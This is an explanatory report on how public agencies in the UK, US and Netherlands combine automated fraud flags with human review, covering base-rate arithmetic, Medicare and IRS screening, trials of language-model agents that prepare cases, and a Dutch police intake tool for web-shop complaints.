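# Human-in-the-loop triage in public-sector fraud detection

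## What fraud triage is and why a flag is not a finding

Fraud triage sorts benefit claims, tax returns, grant applications or complaints into those an agency closes without review, those it sends to a person and those it stops at once. Software makes the first pass and flags cases that look suspicious so that someone will review them. In this report, "analyst" means any official who reviews flagged cases, including caseworkers, adjudicators and examiners. Triage has a "human in the loop" when an analyst must act before a flag can lead to a decision against anyone.

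The National Audit Office's *Using data analytics to tackle fraud and error* (2025) puts the cost of fraud and error to the British taxpayer at between £55 billion and £81 billion in 2023-24. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, reports about $186 billion in improper payments for fiscal year 2025 in *Combating Fraud* (2026). Both totals include honest mistakes as well as fraud.

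### One claim from start to finish

Suppose a woman claims Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people who are out of work or on low pay, and has £17,000 in a savings account. The procedure in this example is mostly that of the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs the benefit.

At intake, she fills in a form about her earnings, rent and savings. DWP can run some routine checks straight away. A routine check follows a fixed procedure and has a recorded answer. For example, DWP can compare the earnings she declared with the tax authority's data.

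Automated screening continues for as long as she draws the benefit. DWP also has a new source of flags, a power to make banks check benefit recipients' accounts against a list of indicators. DWP's *Code of Practice on Eligibility Verification Notices* (2026) governs this power, and the charity CPAG points out that DWP can start using it now that the code has been published. According to Which?'s *Can the DWP check your bank account*, DWP has disclosed two of the indicators: more than £16,000 in savings while on Universal Credit, and an apparent stay abroad of over four weeks while on Pension Credit.

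Her account meets the savings indicator, so the bank sends DWP her name, date of birth and account details. It does not send her transactions, and DWP warns in a factsheet that banks could face a penalty for sharing them. The analyst therefore learns from the flag that the balance is too high, but not where the money came from, whose it is, or whether she knew she had to report it.

Routing determines who reviews a flag and how soon. Many agencies rank flagged cases by risk score and work down from the top, and how many they review depends on staffing. The National Audit Office reports that DWP has investigated only about half of the available alerts on Carer's Allowance, a benefit for people who look after someone, in each year since 2020-21. Until someone opens an alert, the claim is neither cleared nor corrected, and any overpayment keeps growing.

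Some agencies could stop payment as soon as a case is flagged, but the US Department of Labor forbids this for unemployment insurance. When a computer match produces a "hit", state staff must verify it independently and gather the facts before they rule on the issue. Until they have ruled, the state may not stop payment because of the hit or recover money.

Human review begins with the more routine checks, such as a request for a bank statement. If those do not settle the matter, the review becomes an investigation, in which staff gather and weigh evidence that no fixed procedure supplies. The Department of Labor requires that, even when a match rests on wage records from an employer, the state go back to that employer, or make a reasonable attempt to, and give the claimant a chance to respond.

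The analyst may then decide that the award was right, that DWP overpaid her by mistake, or that the case needs a fraud inquiry. DWP promises not to decide entitlement on the bank's information alone. While the bill was before Parliament, critics objected that this promise appeared in a draft code and ministers' statements but was not explicit in the bill. Big Brother Watch and JUSTICE also warn in their *Briefing PAFER Consideration of Lords Amendments* (2025) that officials could still treat the flag itself as suspicious where no other evidence exists. This could happen to a claimant who has no paperwork to explain an old deposit.

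If the decision goes against her, she can appeal, and someone looks at the case afresh. The National Audit Office wants agencies to use what their operational and counter-fraud teams learn to improve the tool continuously. Agencies should also feed appeal outcomes back into the screening system. Otherwise, her case will still count as a correct detection even if she wins her appeal.

Even a diligent agency learns the truth only about cases that someone investigated, a gap that statisticians call selective labels. A fraudulent claim that the software closed looks exactly like an honest one in the data. Agencies can narrow the gap with a random audit, in which analysts review cases drawn by chance, including some that the software would have closed.

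### Deciding, supervising and hearing appeals

Officials often say that "a human is involved", but the phrase can describe very different jobs. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) offers a usable test, which amounts to asking what happens to the case if the person does nothing.

A person is in the loop if no decision can be made until they contribute, a role Baum and Laux compare to a gate. For example, an analyst has this role if they must confirm each overpayment before the agency sends a demand. A mandatory signature also counts, even when signing has become routine.

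A person is on the loop when decisions go out unless that person stops them. For example, an office might send demand letters after 48 hours unless a supervisor pulls them. The supervisor can stop any letter, but the system runs without her, and she has to act before the letter leaves. If she reads the log a week later, she can change the settings for future cases, but that week's letters have already arrived.

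A person who only hears appeals becomes involved even later, and only if the claimant objects. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a guide for London's public bodies, explains that UK data protection law lets people subject to a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects obtain human intervention, express their views and contest the decision. The appeals officer can correct an individual case, which the reader of last week's log cannot, but she never sees the people who did not understand the letter or gave up.

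Other sources use "in the loop" more loosely. *Human Agency and Oversight* includes the EU expert group's definition, which requires that a person can intervene in every decision cycle. A supervisor with a veto would meet that definition. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a person "over the loop", who sets objectives and reviews overall performance. Practical guidance tends to combine roles. The UK Government's AI playbook (2025) asks for human validation of high-risk decisions, regular checks of live tools, and a way for users to report a problem and prompt a human review.

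Fraud triage nearly always mixes human and automated decisions. An analyst may decide every flagged claim while the software closes all the others without human review. In that case, "a human decides" describes the decisions that hurt claimants but not most of the agency's decisions.

Human review can also be a formality. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, argues in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that a process is in effect automated if an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it.

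### Error and fraud

An improper payment is one that an agency should not have made, or made in the wrong amount. GAO's *Improper Payments and Fraud* (2023) defines fraud as obtaining something of value through willful misrepresentation, which can mean a materially false statement made with actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard of its falsity. Every fraudulent payment is improper, but many improper payments involve no fraud. In the US, agency officials can determine that a payment was improper, but only a court or another adjudicative process can determine that it was fraudulent.

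The case of the woman with the savings account shows why fraud is the harder finding. Suppose she declared £9,000 and the bank reports £17,000. If both figures cover the same date and all her savings, the records prove that she declared too little. But they are equally consistent with a misread question, money she holds for her mother, and a lie. Only the lie is fraud, and it differs from the other two in what she knew when she filled in the form, which neither the bank nor DWP has on file.

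Some American states have written this into their rules. Maine's regulation, reproduced in NELP (2015), treats a claimant's wrong report of earnings as error unless there is evidence that the claimant knew it was false or knowingly failed to disclose. Under guidance published by Mass Legal Services (2015), Massachusetts staff send a separate set of questions on fraud and fault. If the claimant contacts them for help with the questions, staff should ask why the overpayment arose and how far the claimant knew, or should have known, to give correct information. Evidence about intent comes largely from such conversations.

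A messy file may belong to an honest person who is bad at forms, and a careful fraudster's file may look clean. "The hallmark of most fraud schemes is that people hide information," Kenneth Dieffenbach, head of the US Pandemic Response Accountability Committee (PRAC), told a House hearing in January 2026. At the same hearing, GAO's chief scientist Sterling Thomas described the output of algorithms as "indicators of fraud" and said it was critical for an expert investigator to look at them (FedScoop, *Government needs more agency buy-in to fight fraud with tech, officials say*).

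Confusing error with fraud can more than double the reported fraud total. News reports said pandemic unemployment insurance lost $191 billion to fraud. According to PRAC's *Improper Payment vs. Fraud*, the Labor Department's inspector general classified $76 billion of that, or about 40%, as fraud.

Sometimes an agency cannot even establish that an error occurred. For fiscal year 2022, GAO lists about $20.3 billion in payments that agencies could not classify as proper or improper because documents were missing or insufficient. England's Department for Education had a similar problem on a smaller scale when it compared more than 250,000 new apprenticeships with payroll data. It could not confirm 7% of them, about 17,500, and the National Audit Office reports that the department was still planning the work to find out whether the cause was mismatched data or fraud and error. Police who handle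 complaints about web shops have the same difficulty, because a missing parcel may be the result of fraud or a failed delivery.

### How rare fraud produces false flags

Even a good screen flags mostly honest people. The figures in the example below are illustrative and don't describe a real agency.

An agency receives 100,000 claims, of which 1% are fraudulent. That share, taken before any screening, is the base rate. Its screening software catches 90% of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. It therefore flags 900 of the 1,000 fraudulent claims and misses 100, which are false negatives. It also flags 4,950 of the 99,000 honest claims, which are false positives. Precision, the share of flagged claims that are fraudulent, is 900 out of 5,850, or about 15%.

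If the base rate falls to 0.1% and the software stays the same, precision drops below 2%.

| Illustrative screen of 100,000 claims | Base rate 1% | Base rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 1,000 | 100 |
| Fraudulent claims flagged | 900 | 90 |
| Fraudulent claims missed (false negatives) | 100 | 10 |
| Honest claims flagged (false positives) | 4,950 | 4,995 |
| All flagged claims | 5,850 | 5,085 |
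| Precision | 15.4% | 1.8% |

A flag multiplies the odds that a claim is fraudulent by 18, because it is 18 times as likely on a fraudulent claim as on an honest one (90% against 5%). At a base rate of 1%, the odds are 1 to 99 before screening and 18 to 99 among flagged claims. At a base rate of 0.1%, the odds start much lower, at 1 to 999, so a flag raises them to only 18 to 999.

Agencies cannot read every claim. If an analyst needs 20 minutes per claim and works 1,650 hours a year, reading all 100,000 claims would take about 20 analysts a year, while reading the 5,850 flagged claims would take a little over one. Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, receives too many claims to read them all. But an agency also cannot act on flagged claims without reading them. If it stopped payment on all 5,850, it would cut off 4,950 honest claimants to catch 900 fraudulent ones.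 If fraud were ten times rarer, analysts would still have 5,085 flagged claims to read, but would find only 90 frauds instead of 900.

A stricter screen helps up to a point. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) models a system that flags a person once enough attributes match a profile. As the required number of matches rises, false flags on innocent people drop very quickly. Past a certain point, the system also begins to miss its real targets, and precision improves more slowly or levels off. The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

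The same arithmetic applies to tools in use. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) examines COMPAS, software that American courts use to predict reoffending, and finds that its flag for violence multiplies the odds by 4.3. In the Florida county that supplied the data, the base rate was 17.3%, which gives a precision of 47%. The projected precision is 18% at a base rate of 5%, and 8% at a base rate of 2%. These projections assume that the tool would separate people equally well in other populations. COMPAS predicts violence rather than fraud, but the calculation is the same for both. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) raises the same problem in air passenger screening, and criticises the EU's Court of Justice for not addressing it in its ruling on passenger data.

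False negatives are harder to count because nobody normally looks for them. One large UK insurer told the National Audit Office that it had trialled a voice-analysis tool on 100 claims its existing checks had not flagged, and 17 proved fraudulent. This is one firm's account of a small sample, but it is a reason not to trust any detection rate, like the 90% in the example, that an agency has calculated from flagged cases alone.

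DWP's screening of Housing Benefit, which helps tenants on low incomes with their rent, provides a rare figure for precision in live public use. Big Brother Watch's *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) reports that two out of three "high risk" cases that staff reviewed in the pilot involved the wrong amount of benefit, a result DWP cited to justify the national rollout. But The Canary (2024), citing the Guardian, reports official figures released under freedom of information law showing that two-thirds of the claims flagged over three years of live use were legitimate. More than 200,000 people had been investigated needlessly, and DWP had spent about £4.4 million on checks that saved no money. A precision of one-third is still more than double that of the example, but DWP counted every wrong award as a success, including honest mistakes, so the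 share of flagged households that had committed fraud was presumably a good deal lower.

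## Which tasks agencies give to software and which to people

A fraud case contains many questions, and software can answer only some of them. In the savings example, software can check whether a balance is above £16,000, but not whether the claimant is holding the money for her mother. An agency can use four tests to divide a case between software and people: whether a check has a fixed answer, whether the evidence is already in a record, whether intent is at issue, and whether the agency could undo a wrong action.

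### The four tests

A check has a fixed answer if any two people who follow the procedure correctly will get the same result. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, applies automated checks called edits to every claim before paying it. GAO's *Medicare* (2026) describes edits that deny claims with missing data and edits that deny claims for services that a provider should not bill together. Edits cannot determine whether a treatment was reasonable and necessary, so CMS has clinicians and trained coders read the patient's medical records, generally for less than 1% of claims.

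Other questions have definite answers that are not in any database. A contractor that investigates Medicare fraud told GAO about hospices that had enrolled at the same address under different suite numbers and were not operating. Software can find a shared address in the enrolment data. But hospice workers often care for patients at home, so an honest hospice may also have only a small office. Somebody has to visit or speak to patients to learn whether a hospice treats anyone.

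Intent is even harder for software to judge. The three Medicare fraud statutes that GAO describes all depend on whether a person acted knowingly. Suppose a clinic bills for 30 hours of work by one therapist on one day. The claims must be wrong, but the owner may have invented them or a clerk may have typed the wrong dates. Software can collect evidence about intent, such as earlier warnings to the clinic, but a person has to weigh it.

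The harder a mistake is to undo, the surer an agency should be before it acts. A tax agency that wrongly holds a refund can release it later, but by then the taxpayer may have missed a rent payment. The Taxpayer Advocate Service (2026), an independent office inside the US tax agency, points out that many people rely on refunds for rent, groceries and medical bills. Paying the wrong person can be just as hard to undo. In *Crushing Fraud*, its annual report for 2025, CMS describes its older approach as "pay and chase" and concedes that by the time it asks for money back, a provider may have spent it or disappeared.

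A task can pass some of these tests and fail others. Matching a claimant's name against a payroll file has a fixed answer and uses an existing record, but stopping her benefit because of the match could leave her without food. Under a US Department of Labor rule, software can do the matching, but staff must verify the match before payment stops.

### Medicare: automatic denials and human suspensions

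CMS receives 4 to 5 million claims a day, and its Center for Program Integrity has roughly 500 staff, according to FedScoop's *With AI assist, CMS has 'longer leash' to fight fraud now*. To review every claim, each employee would have to read 8,000 to 10,000 a day. Instead, the centre's Fraud Prevention System runs about 250 models daily and directs staff to the greatest risks. An official said in a webinar covered by the trade publication MeriTalk that the system had more than 300 models by November 2026.

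An edit applies a rule to a claim and can deny it without human review. A model compares a provider's billing with what CMS expects and alerts staff to anything unusual, such as a sudden spike. An unusual pattern can have causes other than fraud, so CMS's contractors sort the alerts, along with complaints and tips from law enforcement. If the contractors suspect fraud, they open an investigation and may interview patients, visit premises and read claims by hand. They can then refer the provider to the health department's inspector general or recommend that CMS expel it from Medicare.

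The amounts at stake also differ. In the first eight months of 2025, automated edits denied more than 800,000 items or services worth over $141 million, or about $175 each, according to CMS's *Crushing Fraud* (2025). A provider can usually survive a wrong denial of that size. But a payment suspension, which CMS can impose once it has a credible allegation of fraud, stops a provider's Medicare income while investigators work. CMS imposed 537 suspensions in 2025 and had $5.7 billion on hold at the end of the year.

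CMS gives the highest-risk cases to a group of data analysts, investigators, lawyers, health policy experts and law enforcement that it calls the fraud war room. The group meets twice a week for three hours and decides during the meeting which payments should go out. According to CMS, its work in 2025 led to suspensions of $1.8 billion across 249 providers, or about $7 million each. If the group kept to this schedule from its launch in March until December, it had about an hour of meeting time for each provider it suspended, and less if it also discussed providers it decided not to suspend. That is enough time to review a case file that others have prepared, but not much time to assemble one.

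CMS later revoked the billing privileges of 127 of the 249. The annual report gives no outcome for the other 122, some of which may still have been under investigation, so the war room's precision is unknown.

How readily people act on a flag also depends on policy. Jeneen Iwugo, the centre's acting director, told FedScoop that before 2025 CMS would generally drop an action that carried any legal risk, but that it now weighs that risk against the money the action might save. Whether an alert leads to a suspension can therefore depend on the administration.

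In 2023 and 2024, 15 providers allegedly billed Medicare for more than $4 billion in urinary catheters that patients did not need and never received. CMS noticed the scheme early and suspended the providers, which it says prevented over 99% of the payments. But many patients have a second insurer that pays their share of the bill, and CMS did not tell those insurers about suspensions until December 2025. Representatives of private insurers told GAO that their plans may have paid tens of millions of dollars towards the same catheters.

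CMS estimates that it prevented $11.9 billion in potentially fraudulent payments over three years. GAO's analysis breaks the total down by type of action.

| CMS action, fiscal years 2022 to 2024 | Payments prevented (CMS estimates) |
|---|---|
| Revocations and deactivations of providers | $7,962 million |
| Payment suspensions | $2,579 million |
| Recovery of overpayments | $652 million |
| Referrals to law enforcement | $554 million |
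| Automated denials before payment | $132 million |
| Manual claim reviews before payment | $27 million |
| Total | $11,906 million |

Automated denials make up about 1% of the total savings, while suspensions and removals from the programme make up almost nine-tenths. This suggests the models save money mainly by showing people where to look. But the figures for suspensions and removals are the least certain, because they are projections. CMS cannot observe what an expelled provider would have billed, so it has to assume an amount.

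The same caution applies to the agency's newest claim. CMS (2026) reports $41.9 billion in Medicare savings for fiscal year 2025, or $22.30 for every dollar it spent. This is the agency's own figure. It covers payment accuracy as well as fraud, and 68% of it comes from "cost avoidance", which includes revocations and automated denials.

### Tax refunds: from anomaly to identity check

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, holds far more people's money than CMS does, usually in much smaller amounts. When someone files a tax return expecting a refund, machine-learning models check it for anomalies. If they find one, the IRS routes the return into one of several "buckets", as an official put it in FedScoop's *IRS eyes agentic AI tool to help staffers process potential fraud cases*. The agency also compares the return with other data to see whether the risk of identity theft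 or fraud is high.

The largest group of flags concerns identity theft, in which someone files under another person's Social Security number to collect the refund. The IRS used 76 filters to detect it in the 2025 filing season, according to the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) in *The IRS Continues to Improve the Detection and Prevention of Individual Identity Theft* (2026). If a filter selects a return, the IRS generally holds the refund and first tries to confirm from its own data that the named taxpayer filed the return. It cleared 955,000 returns this way in 2024 and the first eleven months of 2025, without sending those taxpayers a letter.

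If the IRS cannot tell from its data whether the taxpayer named on a return filed it, it writes to the taxpayer, who must then prove their identity, usually online but sometimes by phone, by post or at an IRS office. Whether the taxpayer filed the return has a definite answer, but the taxpayer holds the evidence. The IRS has little need to investigate intent separately, because a stranger who files in someone else's name and claims that person's refund can hardly have done so by accident.

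Once a taxpayer has proved his identity, the IRS posts his return within 13 days on average. TIGTA did not assess how long taxpayers take to prove their identity. Other filters may then stop the return again because of the income he reported, and send it to a unit that generally compares his wages and withheld tax with documents from third parties, such as his employer. If the records and his answers still conflict, an IRS employee has to decide what to do.

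The income check is routine, but the IRS may not have the record it needs yet. Employers must send in wage forms by 31 January, but payers of pensions and some gambling winnings have until 31 March. By mid-April 2024, about 20 million returns had reported income from pensions and similar sources, and the IRS did not have the matching form for 15 million of them when they came in. A better model would not help much while those forms are missing. TIGTA recommends an earlier deadline for these forms, and the IRS agrees.

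More than half of the returns that the identity filters select are legitimate. TIGTA puts the share at 52% for returns processed in 2024, down from 55% in 2023 and an average of 59% in the five years before that. In calendar year 2024 the filters selected 4.4 million returns, of which 2.4 million were legitimate. By the end of December the IRS had confirmed identity theft in only 185,000. About 1.8 million were in neither group, presumably in many cases because the filer never answered the letter. Those filers could include both thieves and honest people who had moved.

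Jim Clifford, an IRS official, told FedScoop that the agency is "99% accurate" in stopping attempted identity theft refund fraud. This need not contradict TIGTA's figure, because Clifford appears to mean the share of thefts that the IRS stops, while TIGTA counts the honest returns among those selected. As the base-rate example showed, a screen can catch nearly all fraud and still flag mostly honest people.

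Widening filters to catch more fraud can also flag more legitimate returns. The IRS widened its filters to cover a type of return whose description TIGTA redacted. Selections of that type rose from 78,000 in 2023 to 263,000 in 2024, and the legitimate share rose from 22% to 50%. The change therefore added about 71,000 returns that the IRS had not found to be legitimate and about 114,000 legitimate ones.

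IRS managers defend the holds by arguing that letting a false return through is worse. The victim then waits about 18 months for the IRS to sort out the account, or 600 days according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service's figures for 2026. This is a strong argument for holding a doubtful refund, but most of the people whose refunds are delayed don't benefit from the holds. In 2024 the filters stopped about 13 honest returns for every theft the IRS had confirmed by the end of the year.

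The argument also depends on an easy way to clear a flag. According to the National Taxpayer Advocate's *Annual Report to Congress* (2025), the IRS suspended 2.9 million returns for suspected identity theft in fiscal year 2025 and another 1.0 million for suspected fraud. During the 2026 filing season, the phone line for identity checks had a "level of service" of 21%, down from 29% a year earlier, which the Taxpayer Advocate Service calls unacceptably low. If an honest taxpayer flagged by the software cannot get through, his return stays suspended even though no official has decided anything against him.

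### Student aid, bank accounts and a hotline

The US Office of Federal Student Aid also asks flagged people to identify themselves. Its software screens applications in real time, and flagged applicants can supply more credentials. Colleges then help confirm which applicants are real students. They also tell the office when its settings keep out eligible applicants, so it can adjust the screen's sensitivity, its acting chief operating officer said at the webinar that MeriTalk covered. A college can notice that an admitted student has no aid, which the office could not learn from the flags alone.

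When someone changes a Social Security recipient's bank details, the Social Security Administration sends an automated query to the Treasury, which replies whether the new account looks legitimate. A Treasury official quoted in FedScoop's *Fighting fraud at financial agencies is 'all about prevention' and collaboration* says this has stopped tens of millions of dollars in fraud. The check suits software because it is quick and uses existing records. But it can approve a genuine account that belongs to a thief, or reject an honest recipient's account because the Treasury does not recognise it. A person should therefore contact the recipient before a failed check costs them a month's income.

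The Treasury runs a broader service called Do Not Pay, which checks proposed recipients against a collection of data sources and flags those with a higher risk of fraud. Each government programme decides what to do about the flags it receives. According to the Treasury, the share of programmes fully signed up rose from 4% to 99% in about a year.

Complaints are harder to screen because the evidence is in the complainant's own words. In 2020 the inspector general of the Small Business Administration (SBA), which was lending to businesses during the pandemic, received 800 hotline complaints. In 2021 it received more than 100,000, and the hotline had two full-time staff. If each worked 1,650 hours a year, they would have had about two minutes per complaint.

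In *The Small Business Administration was overwhelmed with hotline complaints*, PRAC, the pandemic oversight committee, describes a model its data scientists built. The model extracts information from the written complaints, links those that seem to concern the same people or businesses, and gives each a risk score, which the inspector general's staff use to decide what to read first. The links may be as useful as the scores, since two people with two minutes per complaint would be unlikely to notice that complaints 300 and 61,000 named the same company.

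The inspector general later counted 40,000 actionable complaints among more than 238,000, or about one in six. PRAC presents this as a success, and staff could not have read every complaint. But only a random audit of the low-ranked complaints would show how many valid ones staff never read.

### From finding cases to preparing them

In all these examples, software finds the case and a person prepares it. Agencies are now testing language models on the preparation as well. The IRS pilot that FedScoop reported in November 2026 uses an "agent", a language model that carries out a series of steps by itself. After a return has been flagged and the taxpayer has replied, the agent reads and summarises the reply, builds the case and passes it to an employee for a decision. Clifford described this as "clerical, rote work" and said that people would still make the judgements. He gave no date for wider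 use.

CMS similarly uses AI tools to organise data, prepare documents for human review and help staff assess possible false positives, while experts remain responsible for decisions before the agency acts. The help with false positives can affect those decisions. If a tool suggests that an alert is probably mistaken, a busy investigator may close it without looking further, and any fraud behind it will go unnoticed.

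The US health department, which includes CMS, uses language models to review audits that people have already done. In May 2026 it announced that it would use ChatGPT and other AI tools to continuously analyse audit reports from all 50 states, according to an Associated Press story carried by WSOC-TV. States, charities and universities that spend at least $1 million a year in federal money must file these audits. Gustav Chiarello, the official in charge, said that until now an audit would land "with a thud" and nobody would act on it. Recipients that fail to file, or to fix the problems in their audits, could lose funding.

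Software can easily detect a missing audit, but deciding whether a state has fixed a problem often takes judgement, and the loss of health funding would be hard to undo. When the Associated Press asked about safeguards against mistakes by the tools, Chiarello replied that officials were evaluating public reports, not uncovering new information. That addresses concerns about secrecy, but a model can also misread a public report. Critics had reason to worry about mistakes, because the administration had already admitted to a major one in data it used to help justify a Medicaid fraud investigation in New York. The story does not attribute that mistake to AI.

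*Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that NatWest, a British bank, built for a related task, talking to customers who report a problem with a payment. The agent asks questions, summarises the answers and sorts the case as fraud, a scam, a dispute or inconclusive, so that the right team receives it. The bank gave existing models detailed written instructions, including its internal policies, rather than training its own model. A second agent watches for signs that a customer is vulnerable or wants to stop, and directs such customers to another channel, such as a specialist team's phone line.

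The researchers tested the agent on simulated customers based on transcripts of old phone calls and the matching case records. Across about 3,000 simulated cases, the best of five models improved sorting accuracy by 30.6% over the bank's old phone menu. When the bank's own experts played the customers, the improvement was 16.0%. Simulated customers may be easier to understand, which is a reason to trust the lower figure more.

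Both figures are relative to the old menu, and the paper gives no accuracy for either system. A 30.6% gain would bring accuracy to about 65% if the menu was right half the time, or about 91% if it was right 70% of the time. The researchers also compared the agent's answers with the outcomes in old case files, so an answer that repeats a staff mistake counts as correct. The task is still reasonable to automate, because a team that receives a case by mistake can usually pass it on. But the right category can depend on intent. A parcel that never came may be a scam or a dispute, depending on whether the seller ever meant to send it.

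In the second study, *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (Sharma, 2026), the agent judged whether mobile payments in a set of artificial records were fraudulent. A conventional classifier first gave each payment a fraud score between 0 and 1, and the agent investigated only uncertain cases, with scores between 0.2 and 0.8. It could look up the payment details, the score and the main reasons for it, the other accounts involved, and the most similar known cases of fraud and honest payment. It then had to answer "fraud", "not fraud" or "escalate", and explain why.

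Sharma tested the agent on 30 fraudulent and 30 honest payments. The agent was right in 39 of the 60 cases (65.0%). The classifier alone, treating any score of 0.5 or more as fraud, was right in 43 (71.7%). The agent overruled the classifier in eight cases and was wrong in six, often with a coherent explanation. It never escalated a case, although the classifier had been unsure about all of them.

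In one of the mistakes, the agent cleared a fraudulent payment that had a fraud score of 0.677 and went to an account that had received money from nine senders. The agent noted both facts and called the score the strongest evidence, but concluded that the payment was legitimate because it resembled the closest legitimate payment in the reference set more than the closest fraudulent one. In all eight disagreements, the agent cleared a payment that the classifier had marked as fraud, and each time it gave this kind of resemblance as a reason.

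Sharma's numbers are small. If the agent's changes were no better than chance, a split at least as uneven as six to two would still occur nearly 30% of the time. The agent also ran on Llama 3.3, a model from 2024, and a newer one might do better. The comparison is still useful for other systems, because without the classifier's results, the agent's explanations would have made it look like an improvement.

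It also matters whether the errors are missed fraud or false alarms. In Sharma's wider data, only about 0.18% of a similar group of uncertain payments were fraudulent. An agent that cleared every payment in such a queue would be right more than 99% of the time but would find no fraud. An agency that judged its agent by overall accuracy could easily overlook that failure.

### Whether the summary shapes the decision

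Officials describe preparing a case as clerical because an employee still makes the decision. But she bases that decision on material someone else has chosen.

Suppose a taxpayer sends the IRS a twelve-page reply and mentions on page nine that her former employer closed and that she has asked for her wage form twice. One summary might read "taxpayer did not provide the wage form", and another "taxpayer says she has requested the form from a closed employer". Both are accurate, but the second is more likely to prompt a phone call instead of a refusal. The difference is greatest when intent is at issue, because such an explanation may be the only evidence that she acted honestly.

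NatWest's results suggest that unfaithful summaries are not rare. Its experts judged whether the agent's closing summary matched the conversation. Atreya and colleagues report only that the scores on this and other measures exceeded a threshold of 75 to 80%, so as many as one summary in five could have had a problem. A taxpayer who replies by post will not see a summary of her letter, so she cannot correct it as a customer still in the chat could.

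The best argument for such agents is that without them, letters may go unread. In April 2026 one IRS department had about 2.9 million pieces of correspondence waiting, and it classed 63% of them as overaged. These were not mainly fraud cases, but the Taxpayer Advocate Service warns that automated processes can hold a refund or start collection while a reply waits to be read. Human clerks also leave things out, and they rarely keep a record of what they looked at. Sharma stored every step of the agent's work, so a reviewer could see which piece of evidence had decided the verdict.

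Agencies could keep much of the benefit by applying the four tests to each task within a case file. A software agent can safely sort pages and extract dates or amounts if each item links back to its page, because these tasks have fixed answers that an employee can check against the original. Deciding which explanation matters has no fixed answer, so the employee should read the person's own account in full before seeing any recommendation. That would take more time, but only on cases where intent or a serious loss is at stake.

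Neither study measured how a summary affects its reader. Sharma's test involved no fraud analysts, and NatWest's experts rated the agent's conversations instead of deciding cases from its summaries. The effect will depend partly on how far reviewers defer to a machine's advice. Before expanding a pilot, an agency could measure it by giving two groups of analysts the same files, one group with the summaries and the other with only the original documents, and comparing their decisions.

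## Non-delivery complaints and the limits of automated classification

A buyer who complains about a missing parcel usually reports that they paid and that nothing came. Both can be true when nobody has committed fraud. Since September 2019 the Dutch police have offered an online tool that collects further facts from complainants, but often only the seller or the courier has the information that would settle the case.

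### Why a parcel may not arrive

Suppose a man pays a web shop €350 for a coffee machine and reports three weeks later that it hasn't arrived. The shop may be fake. It may also be a real business that is waiting for its supplier, or one that took his order in good faith and then went bankrupt. The courier may have lost the machine, in which case the shop has its own complaint against the courier. Or the man may have received the machine and be making a false report to get his money back.

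Under Dutch criminal law, non-delivery is fraud only if the seller deceived the buyer. Odekerken (2024), in *Arguing with incomplete information*, a doctoral thesis that the police helped to fund, summarises fraud under Article 326 of the Criminal Code as misleading someone through false contact details, deceptive tricks or an accumulation of lies. A missing parcel is not evidence of any of these. Odekerken, who helped develop the police tool, writes that many complaints about web shops stemmed from delivery failures rather than fraud, but she gives no percentages.

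The same shop can also move from one category to another. A trader in financial trouble may accept orders honestly in March and go on accepting them in May, when he knows he can't deliver. His March and May customers would file identical complaints.

Sometimes the evidence of fraud appears only when someone compares complaints. One undelivered coffee machine looks like a contract dispute, but sixty from the same seller are harder to explain that way. Fraudehelpdesk's *Persbericht samenwerking politie* (2026) describes a pilot in which this Dutch help desk for fraud victims worked with the police, who could often add information from their own database to a victim's report. With this information, victims could report cases that are punishable mainly because the conduct is systematic.

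The Danish police's *Årsrapport om it-relateret økonomisk kriminalitet anmeldt i 2025* notes that sellers can be victims too, since some send the goods and never receive the agreed payment. Danish reports of fraud in online trading fell by 17% in 2025, to 10,397. The police think one reason may be that most Danish trading platforms now offer to hold the buyer's money until the buyer confirms the sale. This protects buyers from sellers who send nothing, but it also gives dishonest buyers a reason to deny that a parcel arrived.

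### How many complaints the Dutch police receive

In 2024 the Dutch police received 45,000 formal reports of internet fraud, more than 20,000 of them about web shops, according to Security Management's *Nepwebshop van de politie bereikt 125.000 klanten*.

Other counts are higher, mostly because they cover more. NL Times' *More online shopping fraud reports after two years of decline* (2024) gives 33,000 reports of online shopping fraud for the first four months of 2024, almost 14% more than a year earlier. This figure probably includes other kinds of online fraud, since it is hard to reconcile with 45,000 for the whole year. The same article mentions one report every ten minutes, or about 17,400 in four months, and a police spokesperson said that just over half of the cases involved online stores or trading platforms.

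Politie's *Fenomeenbeeld online fraude in infographics* counts almost 70,000 formal reports and less formal notifications in 2023, across eleven forms of online fraud. Fraudehelpdesk's *Terugblik 2025* (2026), which covers every type of fraud, counts 101,734 reports to the help desk in 2025, 60% more than in 2024. SIDN, which runs the .nl internet domain, handled roughly 5,000 reports about possible fake shops in 2025, according to its *5,000 reports about fake .nl webshops in 2025*.

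The police could read every web-shop report, since 20,000 reports at 20 minutes each would occupy about four analysts for a year. If every report also needed two hours of phone calls and checks, the police would need about 28 analysts, although one investigation of a shop can cover many complaints about it. Odekerken writes in the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (Bezou-Vrakatseli, Castagna and colleagues, 2023) that the police don't have enough people to investigate every possible case in detail.

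### How the intake tool works

Before 2019, citizens filled in a fixed web form and often left out important facts, so analysts had to contact them with questions. With the present tool, citizens answer most of those questions while filing their complaint.

The man with the missing coffee machine first describes what happened in his own words. The tool searches his text for fixed patterns of words, such as phrases about paying, and turns the matches into facts. It then shows him these facts, and he can correct any that are wrong.

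The tool then applies 43 rules to the facts. Police experts and the Dutch Public Prosecution Service helped write the rules, which lead to seven possible follow-up actions, including accepting the complaint, consulting a human expert, treating the matter as a civil case and rejecting the complaint.

These rules allow exceptions. Odekerken gives the example of a buyer who has waited three days for a bicycle and concludes that it will never come. If the postal company is on strike, there is an argument that the bicycle will still arrive. This argument defeats his conclusion and therefore also the argument for fraud, which depended on it. If the strike turns out to be over, the argument for fraud can hold again.

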